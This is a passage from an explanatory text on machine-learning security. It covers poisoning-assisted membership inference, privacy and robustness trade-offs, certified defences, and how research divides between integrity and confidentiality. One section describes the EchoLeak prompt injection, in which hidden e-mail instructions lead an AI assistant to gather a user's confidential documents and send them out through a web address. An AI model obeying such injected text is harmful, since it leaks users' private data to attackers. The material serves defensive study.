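Tramèr and colleagues first show this with a classifier that gives each input the majority label among its nearest training examples. Suppose it uses the five nearest, and the customer has pneumonia. The insurer adds four exact copies of the X-ray, two labelled "pneumonia" and two "tuberculosis", and a fifth, slightly altered copy labelled "tuberculosis". If the hospital never had the X-ray, the five nearest examples all come from the insurer, and "tuberculosis" wins by three to two. If the hospital did have it, the original displaces the altered copy, and "pneumonia" wins by three to two. The insurer can therefore tell from the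 classifier's diagnosis alone whether the X-ray was in the training set.

A deep network has no such perfect tie-breaker, but the wrong labels make the correctly labelled original look like an outlier, and training on an outlier changes a model's answer far more than training on a typical example. In one case, models were between 99.99% and 100% confident that a picture showed a ship if they had trained on it, and between 99.98% and 100% confident if they had not. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, confidence ranged from 0.4% to 28.5% for models that had also trained on the correctly labelled original, and from 0% to 2.4% for those that had not. Any confidence above 2.4% then indicated that the model had trained on the original, although the model was now usually wrong about the ship.

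Poisoning the training set with eight mislabelled copies of each of 250 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images made it easier to infer which of those images were members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same likelihood-ratio attack found 59% of members, up from 7% without poisoning. To find half the members, the attack would have wrongly flagged 24% of non-members without poisoning, but only 0.05% with it. By the bound for differential privacy, poisoning also raises the lowest $\varepsilon$ that the training method could have from $\ln 70 \approx 4.2$ to $\ln 590 \approx 6.4$.

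Poisoning most increases the risk to people whose records were previously the safest. Among the 5% of images that were hardest to attack, four mislabelled copies raised the share of members found from 0.1% to 43%. Poisoning made little difference for the 5% that were easiest to attack, because the ordinary attack already found 73% of those members. Poisoning also reduces the computation the attack needs. With 16 copies, an insurer could skip the comparison models, use one confidence threshold for every image, and still find 43% of members.

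Eight images are only about 0.03% of the 25,000 that each model trained on. To save time, Tramèr and colleagues attacked all 250 images at once, using up to 4,000 mislabelled examples, and clean accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. They got similar results with 50 targets, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on so much poison. The insurer would find it harder to control the labels, which the hospital's radiologists assign. Tramèr and colleagues left a clean-label version of the attack to future work. The insurer would also have to choose its customer before the hospital trained the model.

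Labels are a weaker obstacle when several organisations pool their data. Two hospitals might train a joint model with secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique that lets them compute a result together without showing each other their inputs, but each hospital still chooses its own training examples. When one of two partners gave all its images the same label, the share of the other partner's training images it could identify rose from 9% to 16%, again at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The cryptography worked as intended, but it doesn't limit what the finished model reveals.

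The method also works on text. Tramèr and colleagues planted a secret six-digit number in a language model's training data. An attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find the number without poisoning, and 230 after adding 64 poisoned sentences.

Differential privacy would limit all these attacks, because its guarantee holds for any training set, including a poisoned one. A less demanding defence caps the loss on each training example, so that no outlier can influence the model too much. A moderate cap greatly weakened the targeted attack at low false-positive rates but left ordinary membership inference largely intact. A much stricter cap reduced ordinary membership inference almost to guessing, but lowered clean accuracy from 91% to 87%. Even then, poisoning could make the remaining leak up to three times as large.

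### Adversarial training and membership leakage

A defence against one kind of attack can make the other easier. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tests membership inference on models with and without defences against evasion. The table gives the results for three versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the accuracy of the better of two attacks; guessing would score 50%.

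| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Membership inference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0% | 0% | 57.43% |
| Projected gradient descent | 87.25% | 96.08% | 46.61% | 75.67% |
| Distributional | 90.10% | 40.56% | 25.92% | 67.16% |
| Difference-based | 87.99% | 76.06% | 46.50% | 67.08% |

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer everywhere in a small region around each training image, so each image influences more of the model's behaviour. But the resulting robustness is much weaker on new images. After training with projected gradient descent, a CIFAR-10 model withstood the attack on 96% of training images but only 47% of test images. An insurer could therefore try to fool a model on its customer's X-ray and guess "member" if the attempt failed. At the CIFAR-10 rates, the insurer would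 be right about 96% of members and 53% of non-members, or roughly 75% overall. This is nearly as accurate as the best attack in the table and requires only the model's predicted labels.

How much a robust model leaks depends partly on how it was trained. The difference-based method, which penalises the model when an attack changes its output, was just as robust on test images as projected gradient descent but leaked much less. Song and colleagues report only average accuracy, so their results do not show how many members an attacker could identify with few false positives. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) cites a proof that a larger training set reduces the additional leak. The most robust recent models were trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, so they may leak less than those from 2019.

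Evasion techniques can also reveal which records were used to train a model that has no such defence. In *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025) count the steps needed to turn a record into an adversarial example, and use this number to infer whether the record was in the training set. They report strong results with both white-box and black-box access. The attack works even if nobody acts on the wrong label, because the attacker needs only the count.

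### Robust models and recognisable faces

Newer research connects robustness to a more direct leak. In a model inversion attack, the attacker searches for images that a model strongly associates with a class. If each class is a person, this can produce a recognisable face. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that standard tests had underestimated this leakage. When they adapted the attack to each model with simple changes, leakage on FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs, was 1.16 to 6.59 times as high. The largest increases were among the defences with the strongest reported privacy.

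With these better measurements, leakage closely tracked robustness to adversarial examples, both across recent privacy defences and across ordinary ways of training. A likely reason is that an undefended network can recognise a person partly by faint patterns that people don't see and that small changes to the image destroy. An attacker who reconstructs those patterns gets something that looks like noise. A robust network has to rely more on features that survive small changes, such as the shape of a nose, so its reconstructions look more like the person. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) likewise attributes the protection to features that are not robust. If this is right, some privacy defences work by making models easier to fool. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a practical defence can reduce reconstruction without doing so.

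*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* also cites work showing that model extraction is often more effective against adversarially trained models. The reason isn't clear, but Duddu and colleagues suggest that a robust model gives the same answer to many neighbouring inputs, so an attacker needs fewer queries to learn its behaviour.

### Noise borrowed from differential privacy

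*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) uses differential privacy to defend against evasion. It applies the definition to a single image instead of a training set, treating the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Its method, PixelDP, adds random noise inside the network so that a small change to the image can change the distribution of the scores only by a limited amount.

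Let $A_k(x)$ be the noisy network's score for class $k$. For any permitted change $\alpha$ to the image, the average score over the noise satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}[A_k(x+\alpha)] + \delta$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and an X-ray has average scores of 0.80 for pneumonia, 0.15 for tuberculosis and 0.05 for no finding. An attacker who stays within the limit can't lower the pneumonia score below $(0.80 - 0.01)/e^{0.5} \approx 0.48$ or raise the tuberculosis score above $0.15 \times e^{0.5} + 0.01 \approx 0.26$, so pneumonia keeps the highest score. If the scores were 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the pneumonia score could fall to 0.36 and the tuberculosis score could rise to 0.50. Because these ranges overlap, the method can't certify the diagnosis, although an attacker might still be unable to change it.

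Lecuyer and colleagues made this work on ImageNet, which was too large for earlier certified defences. The defence lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered images from 77.5% to 68.3%, and the network could certify correct answers for about 60% of images against changes of up to 0.1. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. A change of 0.1 is very small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it would move each colour value by less than half of one of its 255 steps. When real attacks made larger changes, of size 0.5, the undefended ImageNet model's accuracy was 11%, while the defended model's stayed above 60%. Certifying an answer typically took about 300 runs of the network, each with fresh noise, and 42 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

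Lecuyer and colleagues point out that PixelDP does not guarantee the privacy of the training data. It limits the effect of changing a pixel in a new image, but does not limit the effect of removing a patient from the training set. A hospital using it would have a defence against the dishonest clinic but not against the insurer.

Training with differential privacy does not reliably prevent evasion either. Duddu and colleagues cite studies in which this training left records closer to the decision boundary, where a smaller change can flip the label. Some of these models seemed robust because their gradients had become uninformative, but attacks that did not use gradients still worked. Other research found that differentially private models can be robust with the right training settings.

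### The search for a general rule

Duddu and colleagues try to explain such interactions through overfitting and memorisation. They list factors that influence both, such as model size, the number of unusual records and the distance between training records and the decision boundary. They then record how each defence changes each factor, and how each factor affects each attack. For example, the framework predicts that adversarial training helps membership inference because it makes members easier to distinguish from non-members. This prediction agrees with the experiments.

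But the factors can have opposite effects. Adversarial training also moves most training records away from the decision boundary, which on its own should make membership inference harder. A researcher has to use expert judgement to decide which factor dominates. Duddu and colleagues report that their predictions match most of the published results, but they built the framework from the same literature. They ran new experiments on only two interactions, and neither involved a defence against an integrity attack.

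The survey is more useful as a collection of specific conflicts. Removing outliers from the training data helps against poisoning, but the retrained model may memorise other records and expose them instead. In watermarking, a model's owner plants unusual examples in the training data in order to recognise a stolen copy later by its answers. Most watermarks are in effect backdoors, so they only work if the model is open to poisoning. *Landseer* (2026), a tool for testing combinations of defences, confirmed an earlier finding that adversarial training suppresses these watermarks in most cases. A hospital that used adversarial training to make its classifier harder to fool could therefore lose its means of proving that a clinic had stolen it.

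In language models too, a defence against one risk can change others. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) examined 18 deployments of defences that had achieved their main purpose, and measured their effects on other risks. Of 97 comparisons, 79 showed a statistically significant change, where about five would be expected by chance. Of these changes, 42 were harmful and 37 beneficial; for privacy defences, 11 were harmful and 12 beneficial. On the same model, one safety method reduced a measure of privacy risk by 33.5%, while another more than tripled it.

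A developer therefore can't assume that a defence against one kind of attack will strengthen or weaken protection against the other. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing these interactions, notes that no one has yet comprehensively evaluated the factors behind them. Until someone does, the developer has to test the finished model against both kinds of attack.

### A prompt injection that leaks documents

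With language models, one attack can violate integrity and confidentiality almost at once. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a user's e-mails and documents to answer questions. An outsider could send the user an ordinary-looking e-mail with hidden instructions for the assistant. If the assistant later retrieved that e-mail to answer a question from the user, it could follow the instructions, gather confidential information from the user's other material and put it into a web address in its answer. The user's software would then contact that address automatically, passing the information to the attacker. The user didn't have to click on anything or even open the e-mail. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability and said no customers had been affected.

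The attack first violates integrity by making the model produce output that neither the user nor the owner intended. The harm comes when the information leaves the organisation, which violates confidentiality. Injected instructions could also attack availability by making the assistant stop answering, so NIST lists prompt injection under all three goals.

An attack can also break integrity without breaking confidentiality. Suppose a company blocks its assistant from contacting outside addresses. In 100 test attacks, the assistant might follow the injected instructions 40 times without leaking a single document. Its integrity would be as weak as before, and an attacker might still mislead users, but could no longer steal documents this way. A tester would report a success rate of 0% if they counted only leaks, but 40% if they counted only how often the assistant followed the instructions.

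A study that defines confidentiality attacks as those that reveal training data or the model would miss a leak like EchoLeak, which exposes neither.

### Naming the means or the harm

Each of these attacks gets a different label depending on whether one looks at the attacker's means or at the final harm:

| Attack | By means | By final harm |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a classifier to fool the original | Confidentiality, then integrity | Integrity |
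| Mislabelling copies of an X-ray to find out if it was in the training set | Integrity, then confidentiality | Confidentiality |
| Counting the steps to an adversarial example | Integrity | Confidentiality |
| Injecting instructions that send out documents | Integrity | Confidentiality |

Two defences also connect integrity and confidentiality. Adversarial training can harm confidentiality even though it defends integrity. PixelDP uses a method from confidentiality research but protects only integrity.

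The harm is the better basis for an attack's main label, because the hospital needs to know who will suffer and what it has to measure. If an insurer uses poisoned data to identify an HIV patient, the hospital has to warn the patient and find out how many others are at risk.

But the means of an attack determine which defences can work, so recording both labels keeps a hospital from overlooking defences it needs. If it files the insurer's attack only under "confidentiality", it might round its confidence values and never check where its training images came from. If it files the copying clinic's attack only under "integrity", it might concentrate on adversarial training and leave the number of queries unlimited.

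Labeling an attack by its final harm also requires a rule for where the chain of harms ends. The clinic copies the model to fool it, and fools it to defraud an insurer, so the last harm is financial. To be useful for security, the label has to refer to the last property of the hospital's system that the attacker violates, which here is the integrity of the diagnosis.

Even then, the hospital may not know which label applies. A clinic that wants free diagnoses and a clinic that is planning fraud can send the same queries while building their copies of the model. The hospital can recognise the copying from its query log, but the harm depends on what the clinic does with the copy.

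## How far research concentrates on integrity

Berghoff and colleagues leave out confidentiality because they think integrity matters more in computer vision. Other researchers choose integrity attacks because they consider them the most common kind. Counting papers is one way to check this, but the result depends heavily on who collected the papers and why.

### Counting papers

In their 2016 survey, Papernot and colleagues sorted attacks on trained models into a table by the attacker's goal and access. Thirteen different works (76%) appear under integrity and four under privacy, which here includes theft of the model. Two of the four privacy works, Shokri's on membership inference and Tramèr's on model extraction, had come out that year, so research on these attacks had barely begun.

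This percentage can't be applied to the whole field, because Papernot and colleagues chose works to illustrate each branch of research, not to show its size. They also discuss attacks during training only as a threat to integrity. They argue that whether an attacker can read the data during training depends on access to the computer system, so they leave this to conventional security. Their 2016 survey includes no attacks that poison training data to expose other people's records, which *Truth Serum* showed was possible six years later.

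A much larger count comes from a list of papers on adversarial examples kept by Nicholas Carlini, who also co-wrote several of the confidentiality studies described earlier. In a reading guide last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) put the list at more than 1,000 papers. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025. A research group at Waseda now continues it automatically and added 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, or about eight a day.

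Nearly all of this research concerns integrity, but the newer figure is less reliable. The Waseda group trained a classifier on Carlini's entries to recognise papers with similar wording, and includes any paper that scores at least 40%. In tests, the classifier had an AUC of 0.998, so it almost always ranked a paper from the list above one that didn't belong. But far more papers don't belong on the list than do. If the classifier processed 200,000 papers and wrongly admitted only 0.2% of them, it would add 400 papers that Carlini might have left out.

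The 226 papers for August 2026 include an evasion attack on chest X-rays, which clearly belongs on the list. They also include a denial-of-service attack on speech models, which concerns availability, and two papers on confidentiality: a defence against model extraction and an attack that reconstructs faces from face recognition models.

The figures for confidentiality are much smaller. In 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers that introduced methods for copying a model's behaviour. Carlini's original list is about 141 times as long, but that ratio is a poor measure of the overall balance between integrity and confidentiality research. His list covers both attacks and defences, while the 97 papers all propose new attacks of a single kind. The smaller count also leaves out work on membership inference, training data extraction and differential privacy.

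Oliynyk and colleagues also excluded papers on copying a model only to fool the original. Such papers are more likely to appear on a list of adversarial-example research. But even if the full confidentiality literature were twenty times as large as their collection, it would have 1,940 papers, about a seventh of Carlini's total. Integrity is probably the larger field, but these figures aren't enough to estimate by how much.

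Vassilev and colleagues report more than 11,354 references on adversarial machine learning on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024, but they don't divide this total by goal. Subtracting Carlini's list from it would not give the number of confidentiality papers, because his list covers different years. It would be better to label a random sample of 400 of the papers by hand, which would be enough to estimate integrity's share to within about five percentage points.

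### Security surveys and vision conferences

The balance appears more even in surveys from security research. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) collects 16 surveys of work on AI security and privacy, mostly from leading security conferences. Judging by their titles, seven are about integrity, seven are about confidentiality and two are about both. The confidentiality surveys cover topics such as membership inference, model extraction and the reconstruction of training data. One of the integrity surveys is about protections against jailbreaks, which NIST would classify as misuse.

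Integrity and confidentiality have the same number of surveys, but those surveys may cover different numbers of papers. Zhang also counted the attack papers that each survey cites. The totals are 391 for the integrity surveys and 278 for the confidentiality surveys, with some papers counted more than once. A single survey of black-box evasion accounts for 172 of the integrity papers. Without it, the integrity total would be 219, lower than the confidentiality total.

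The balance a researcher sees between integrity and confidentiality may therefore depend on which conferences they follow. Zhang's surveys come mainly from security conferences, but more than half of the 1,162 papers they cite on attacks and defences appeared in AI conferences and journals. At three major computer-vision conferences, there were between 4.6 and 17 cited attack papers for every cited defence paper. Zhang thinks this probably reflects the long influence of research on adversarial examples. Someone who mainly reads vision papers could easily conclude that AI security is mostly about evasion, even though security surveys cover plenty of work on confidentiality.

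### Whether language models have narrowed the gap

Language models have given researchers new reasons to study confidentiality. Zhang cites a 2025 survey that describes a surge in research on membership inference after the release of the GPT models, but says many of these studies rely on weak evaluations. Research on prompt injection and jailbreaks has also been active, and both topics appear often in Waseda's list for August 2026. If the numbers of integrity and confidentiality papers both double, integrity's share stays the same.

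Zhang's counts are not enough to show whether that share has changed. Surveys take time to write and publish, so they miss much of the newest work. One survey of membership inference on large models cites 25 attack papers, while four surveys of language model safety, mostly about jailbreaks, cite between 25 and 53 each. These totals are fairly close, but they partly depend on each survey's scope.

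NIST's index of attacks gives clearer evidence that the variety of confidentiality attacks has grown. For predictive models such as classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues list seven kinds of integrity attack and four kinds of privacy attack. For generative models, they list six kinds of integrity attack and nine kinds of privacy attack. The new privacy attacks include extracting a developer's hidden instructions to a model, obtaining information from other users' conversations and gaining access to resources connected to a model, such as a company's documents.

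Three of the nine also appear under integrity: backdoor poisoning, direct prompt injection and indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions come from material the model reads. This overlap makes it harder to count the research on each kind of attack. Suppose a collection of 100 papers on attacking language models has 30 that clearly concern integrity, 30 that clearly concern confidentiality and 40 on prompt injection. Integrity's share would be 70% if all the prompt injection papers counted towards it and 30% if none did. EchoLeak, the attack that made an assistant send out confidential information, would count under integrity if classified by its method and under confidentiality if classified by its harm.

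Language models give researchers much more to study about confidentiality than image classifiers did. But none of these counts shows whether confidentiality's share of the research has grown since 2023.

### What attackers do and what companies fear

Even a perfect count of papers would show only what researchers study. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry compared research on adversarial machine learning with practice. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients to make adversarial examples, as most white-box attacks in the literature do.

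Attackers might not use gradient-based attacks against network intrusion detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that a real attacker doesn't have the detector's parameters and usually can't query it from outside. Network traffic is also harder to alter than an image because its features depend on one another. For example, sending more data packets also changes the total number of bytes. The paper considers it more practical to make simple changes without any knowledge of the model.

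Evasion may still be common. The phishing websites used cropped and blurred images to evade a detector, and their creators didn't need gradients to do it. The number of papers on gradient attacks doesn't show how often people use such tricks. It is also hard to tell from recorded incidents which kind of attack is more common, because successful attacks of both kinds can go unnoticed.

Companies also worry about confidentiality. Oliynyk and colleagues report that practitioners are concerned about model theft, and some AI laboratories complained in 2026 about large-scale copying. This evidence does not show whether practitioners rank model theft above evasion or poisoning.

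The results of a survey that asked companies to rank attacks would depend heavily on who answered. A company that sells access to its model has good reason to fear model theft, while the maker of a spam filter has more reason to fear evasion. If 30 companies that sell model access and 10 spam filter makers each named their greatest fear, model theft might come first by three to one. With the numbers reversed, evasion would come first by the same margin. Anyone comparing such rankings with research would need to know what the companies do and what they would lose in an attack.

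### The argument from prevalence

Some researchers justify studying evasion by its supposed prevalence. Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, study how image size and contrast affect attacks and defences. They divide attacks into evasion, poisoning and extraction, and include the theft of sensitive training data under extraction. They focus on evasion because, they say, it makes up "the majority of adversarial attacks" and is therefore the most studied type. They give no figures to support this.

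If "common" refers to real-world attacks, Pan and Zufelt's claim needs evidence about real attackers. If it refers to attacks in the research literature, the argument is circular, because it amounts to claiming that researchers study evasion most because they study it most. Pan and Zufelt didn't need the claim to justify their experiments, because whether larger images are easier to attack is a reasonable question about evasion even if most real attackers are trying to steal models.

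Pan and Zufelt had a better reason for choosing white-box attacks. Most popular attack methods use gradients, and the two researchers wanted their results to be easy to compare with earlier work. Researchers who study evasion can use familiar datasets, attacks and limits on pixel changes, while those who study model copying often lack comparable results. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes how a "standard" threat model grew out of research on adversarial examples. Most studies therefore measure robust accuracy, although it is unclear how well this threat model fits real deployments.

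Reasonable choices of this kind can sustain an imbalance. Suppose a field has published 80 papers on integrity and 20 on confidentiality, and researchers are about to write another 100:

| How researchers choose their topics | Integrity papers afterwards | Integrity's share |
|---|---:|---:|
| In proportion to existing papers | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| Always the more common topic | 180 of 200 | 90% |
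| Half on each topic | 130 of 200 | 65% |

In the first case, the old imbalance continues even if confidentiality attacks have become the greater danger. If everyone chooses the more common topic because it offers the most work to compare with, the imbalance grows. Even if researchers split their new work equally, integrity still makes up most of the total because of the older papers. A running total such as Carlini's is therefore weak evidence of what researchers are choosing to study now.

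Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) give a different impression of the field in *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning*. They collected over 170 papers, mostly on evasion, which they consider a more practical threat than other attacks. But they say that current security research in deep learning focuses on both confidentiality and integrity, which they contrast with attacks on availability. Although they give no count either, their remark shows that not all specialists in evasion see confidentiality as neglected.

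### Three meanings of "adversarial attack"

The term "adversarial attack" can make evasion seem even more dominant than it is, because some papers use it only for evasion. Pan and Zufelt use it broadly enough to include theft of a model or its training data. In their 2024 survey of attacks on vision, Zhang and colleagues first use it for evasion and poisoning, and put the extraction of information in a separate category, but then limit it to evasion for simplicity. Li and colleagues also use it only for evasion.

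Suppose there are 100 papers, of which 60 study evasion, 15 poisoning and 25 confidentiality. Evasion's share of "adversarial attacks" then depends on the definition:

| What "adversarial attack" covers | Papers included | Evasion's share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Evasion, poisoning and confidentiality attacks | 100 | 60% |
| Evasion and poisoning | 75 | 80% |
| Evasion only | 60 | 100% |

Most adversarial attacks are evasion attacks under any of these definitions. Under the last, this is true regardless of what researchers study. But a figure based on a narrow definition can mislead when it is repeated as a fact about all attacks on machine learning.

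The name of the whole field can also be used for only part of it. Carlini's reading guide is for people who ask how to start studying adversarial machine learning, but it covers only evasion, which he describes as a sub-field. Carlini (2019) titled a talk *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning* and changed this on the next slide to "Adversarial (Examples in) Machine Learning". Someone who sees only the title could mistake a part of the field for the whole.

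Search terms can bias a count of papers in the same way. Neither *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* nor *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* has "adversarial" in its title. A researcher who searched titles for "adversarial attack" would find many papers on evasion but miss these two, which are among the best-known papers on confidentiality.

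## The arguments for limiting a study to integrity

Researchers could offer four reasons for leaving confidentiality out of a study. Integrity may matter more in their application, or it may be easier to measure. Their experiments may contain no secrets for an attacker to steal. Confidentiality may also have its own remedies, so that somebody else can study it separately. These are better reasons than saying that most research concerns integrity, which, even if true, does not alone justify leaving confidentiality out.

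### The reasons authors give

Researchers rarely defend the scope of a study at length, so some of these arguments are inferences from how they work rather than reasons they have stated.

In the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues cover both integrity and confidentiality, but leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity. They also consider only what leaks from a deployed model, not what an attacker could steal during training. In their 2024 survey of attacks on vision, Zhang and colleagues name all three traditional security goals but cover only evasion. They use examples such as pedestrian detection and automated checkouts to explain why evasion matters, but when they set this scope they give no reason for leaving out confidentiality.

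Berghoff and colleagues focused their 2020 review on integrity because they considered it the most relevant threat in the applications that interested them. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues set aside the secrecy of data during training because they regarded it as a matter of access control.

| Argument | Stated as a reason | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity matters more in the application | By Berghoff and colleagues, for computer vision | |
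| Integrity is easier to measure | | From the metrics researchers use |
| The experiment has nothing left to hide | | From white-box tests and public benchmark data |
| Confidentiality has separate remedies | By Papernot and colleagues, for the training stage only | For finished models |

### Relevance to the application

Berghoff and colleagues wrote their review with two main applications in mind, biometric identification and highly automated driving. Failures there may be disastrous or even fatal, which is a good reason to concentrate on integrity.

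The argument is strongest for driving. If a developer trains a traffic-sign model on photographs of public roads, an attacker who recovers one of the photographs will usually learn little that a passing motorist could not see. The developer may still worry that someone will steal the model, but an attack that makes a car misread a stop sign can kill someone.

The argument is weaker for biometrics, because the training data are people's faces. Papernot and colleagues point out that model inversion normally recovers an average of a class's inputs rather than a particular training record, but in face recognition that average is a picture of one person. An impostor at a border gate may still be a greater danger than a leak. That would justify giving integrity more attention, but it would not show that the system needs no confidentiality protection.

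The argument doesn't apply to the hospital. Berghoff and colleagues say that confidentiality attacks may have far-reaching consequences in other applications and need further research. Their medical example is close to what the insurer is trying to do.

A different objection concerns the integrity attacks that researchers actually study. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubt that tiny changes to an input have much to do with real attackers. They looked for a product, service or system whose attacker would have to make changes that nobody could detect, and found no compelling example. Attackers with more freedom were easy to find:

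| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with undetectable changes | No compelling example |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything that contains what the attacker needs | Spam with an advertisement, or working malware |
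| Anything at all | A fake face to unlock a stolen phone |

Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get it past software that recognises copyrighted video. The stream can look very different from the original, with a wide border or odd cropping, because the viewers only want to see the fight. A limit on how much each pixel may change would exclude most of what the streamer does to avoid detection.

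Gilmer and colleagues also examine the stop sign, perhaps the most common example in papers on small changes to inputs. An attacker who wants to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Self-driving cars must cope with missing signs anyway, since signs sometimes blow over. Gilmer and colleagues therefore see no obvious benefit in a classifier that resists small changes but recognises ordinary signs less well.

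A defence that lowers clean accuracy can even help an attacker who doesn't alter the inputs. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs and hopes the model gets one wrong. The undefended CIFAR-10 network discussed earlier misclassifies 5.22% of ordinary photographs, so an attacker would need about 19 attempts on average to find an error. The 2018 model with adversarial training misclassifies 12.86%, so the attacker would need only about eight.

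Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper who had also helped to introduce the fast gradient sign method, disagreed on this point. He argued that the number of errors usually matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. The fast gradient sign method reliably finds such errors in undefended models. Goodfellow also defended research on small changes as basic research that might later become useful for security.

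Berghoff and colleagues can answer most of this objection because they define integrity much more broadly than resistance to invisible changes. Their review covers poisoned data and tampered pre-trained models. In one example, an attacker plants a backdoor that makes a classifier read a stop sign with a plainly visible yellow sticky note as a speed limit of 100.

Most of the realistic attackers in the table also want a wrong output, so Gilmer and colleagues give no reason to study integrity less. Their objection applies to studies that test only tiny changes but justify the work by the danger of car crashes. That danger doesn't make the test relevant if nobody who wanted to cause a crash would attack that way.

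### Ease of measurement

A researcher who tests a classifier has a label for every image and can count the wrong answers. A leakage test requires records known to be in the training set, others known to be outside it, and often many comparison models. Papernot and colleagues noted that most performance metrics centre on integrity. This may explain why some researchers study only integrity, though their paper doesn't offer it as a reason to neglect confidentiality.

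True non-members can be hard to find for large language models. Some researchers used text from after a model's training cutoff as non-members, a practice that Hayes and colleagues also criticise. In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how much this distorts the results.

They trained a simple classifier to separate supposed members from supposed non-members by counting words. It never used the language model, so it could not detect memorisation. The table compares its AUC, where 0.5 is random guessing, with results earlier researchers reported for real membership inference attacks on the same data sets.

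| Texts | Attack on a language model | Word counts alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Copyrighted books | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.86 | 0.997 |
| Academic papers | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On Wikipedia, the classifier relied mainly on years such as 2014 and 2023. For the Project Gutenberg books, Meeus and other researchers had tried to avoid the problem by choosing members and non-members with similar original publication dates. But Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the beginning and end of its files, and the word counts reflected the change. After the first and last tenth of each book were removed, the AUC was still 0.89, partly because the books Project Gutenberg released later contained fewer old-fashioned spellings and offensive words.

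A random split avoids this, and some developers publish their training data together with test documents that they set aside at random before training. On seven parts of one such collection, word counts gave an AUC between 0.48 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Meeus and colleagues then used data of this kind to test older attacks and five recent ones on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and none did significantly better than guessing. The high scores in earlier papers are therefore weak evidence that the attacks worked.

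Even a random split may leave parts of a "non-member" in the training data, because web pages copy from one another. In one study that Meeus and colleagues cite, member and non-member Wikipedia articles shared 32.5% of their short word sequences on average, and the overlap for computer code reached 76.9%. Removing the overlapping documents helps only up to a point. When the researchers removed them aggressively, the remaining non-members were so unusual that a classifier could again identify them from word counts, with an AUC of 0.86 for code.

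All this supports the measurement argument for membership inference on large language models. It gives much less support to studies of image classifiers, which are the most likely to cover only evasion. If a small classifier takes an hour to train, 200 comparison models take a little over eight days on one machine. Shokri and colleagues used up to 100 comparison models for image classifiers. Even for a large language model, one training run is enough for a fair test if the developer plans the random split in advance. An outsider who gets the model after its release usually can't do this.

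### Robustness results that failed

The argument also assumes that researchers can measure integrity reliably, but a robust accuracy means little if the attack behind it was weak.

*Obfuscated gradients* are gradients that a defence has made useless to an attacker, often without removing the errors that the attacker could have used them to find. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three types. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for example because the defence includes a step that has no useful gradient. Stochastic gradients vary at random because the defence randomises the network or its input. Exploding or vanishing gradients become extremely large or small, often because the defence passes the input through a network many times.

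A shattered gradient can mislead a tester, as the linear model used earlier to explain evasion shows. That model gives a healthy patient's X-ray a score of +2. Suppose the developer rounds each feature to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before it reaches the model. A very small change to a feature almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero. The fast gradient sign method then has no direction to move in and returns the X-ray unchanged, so the tester wrongly concludes that the attack never succeeds.

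But an attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding step were not there, which gives the original directions, and move each feature by 0.25 as before. This is exactly five rounding steps, so the rounding doesn't undo any of the change. The score falls from +2 to −0.5 and the diagnosis changes, just as it would without the defence. The tester would have wrongly reported perfect robustness.

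*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found this weakness in real defences. The paper developed an attack technique for each of the three types and tested the techniques on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The attacks circumvented seven of them.

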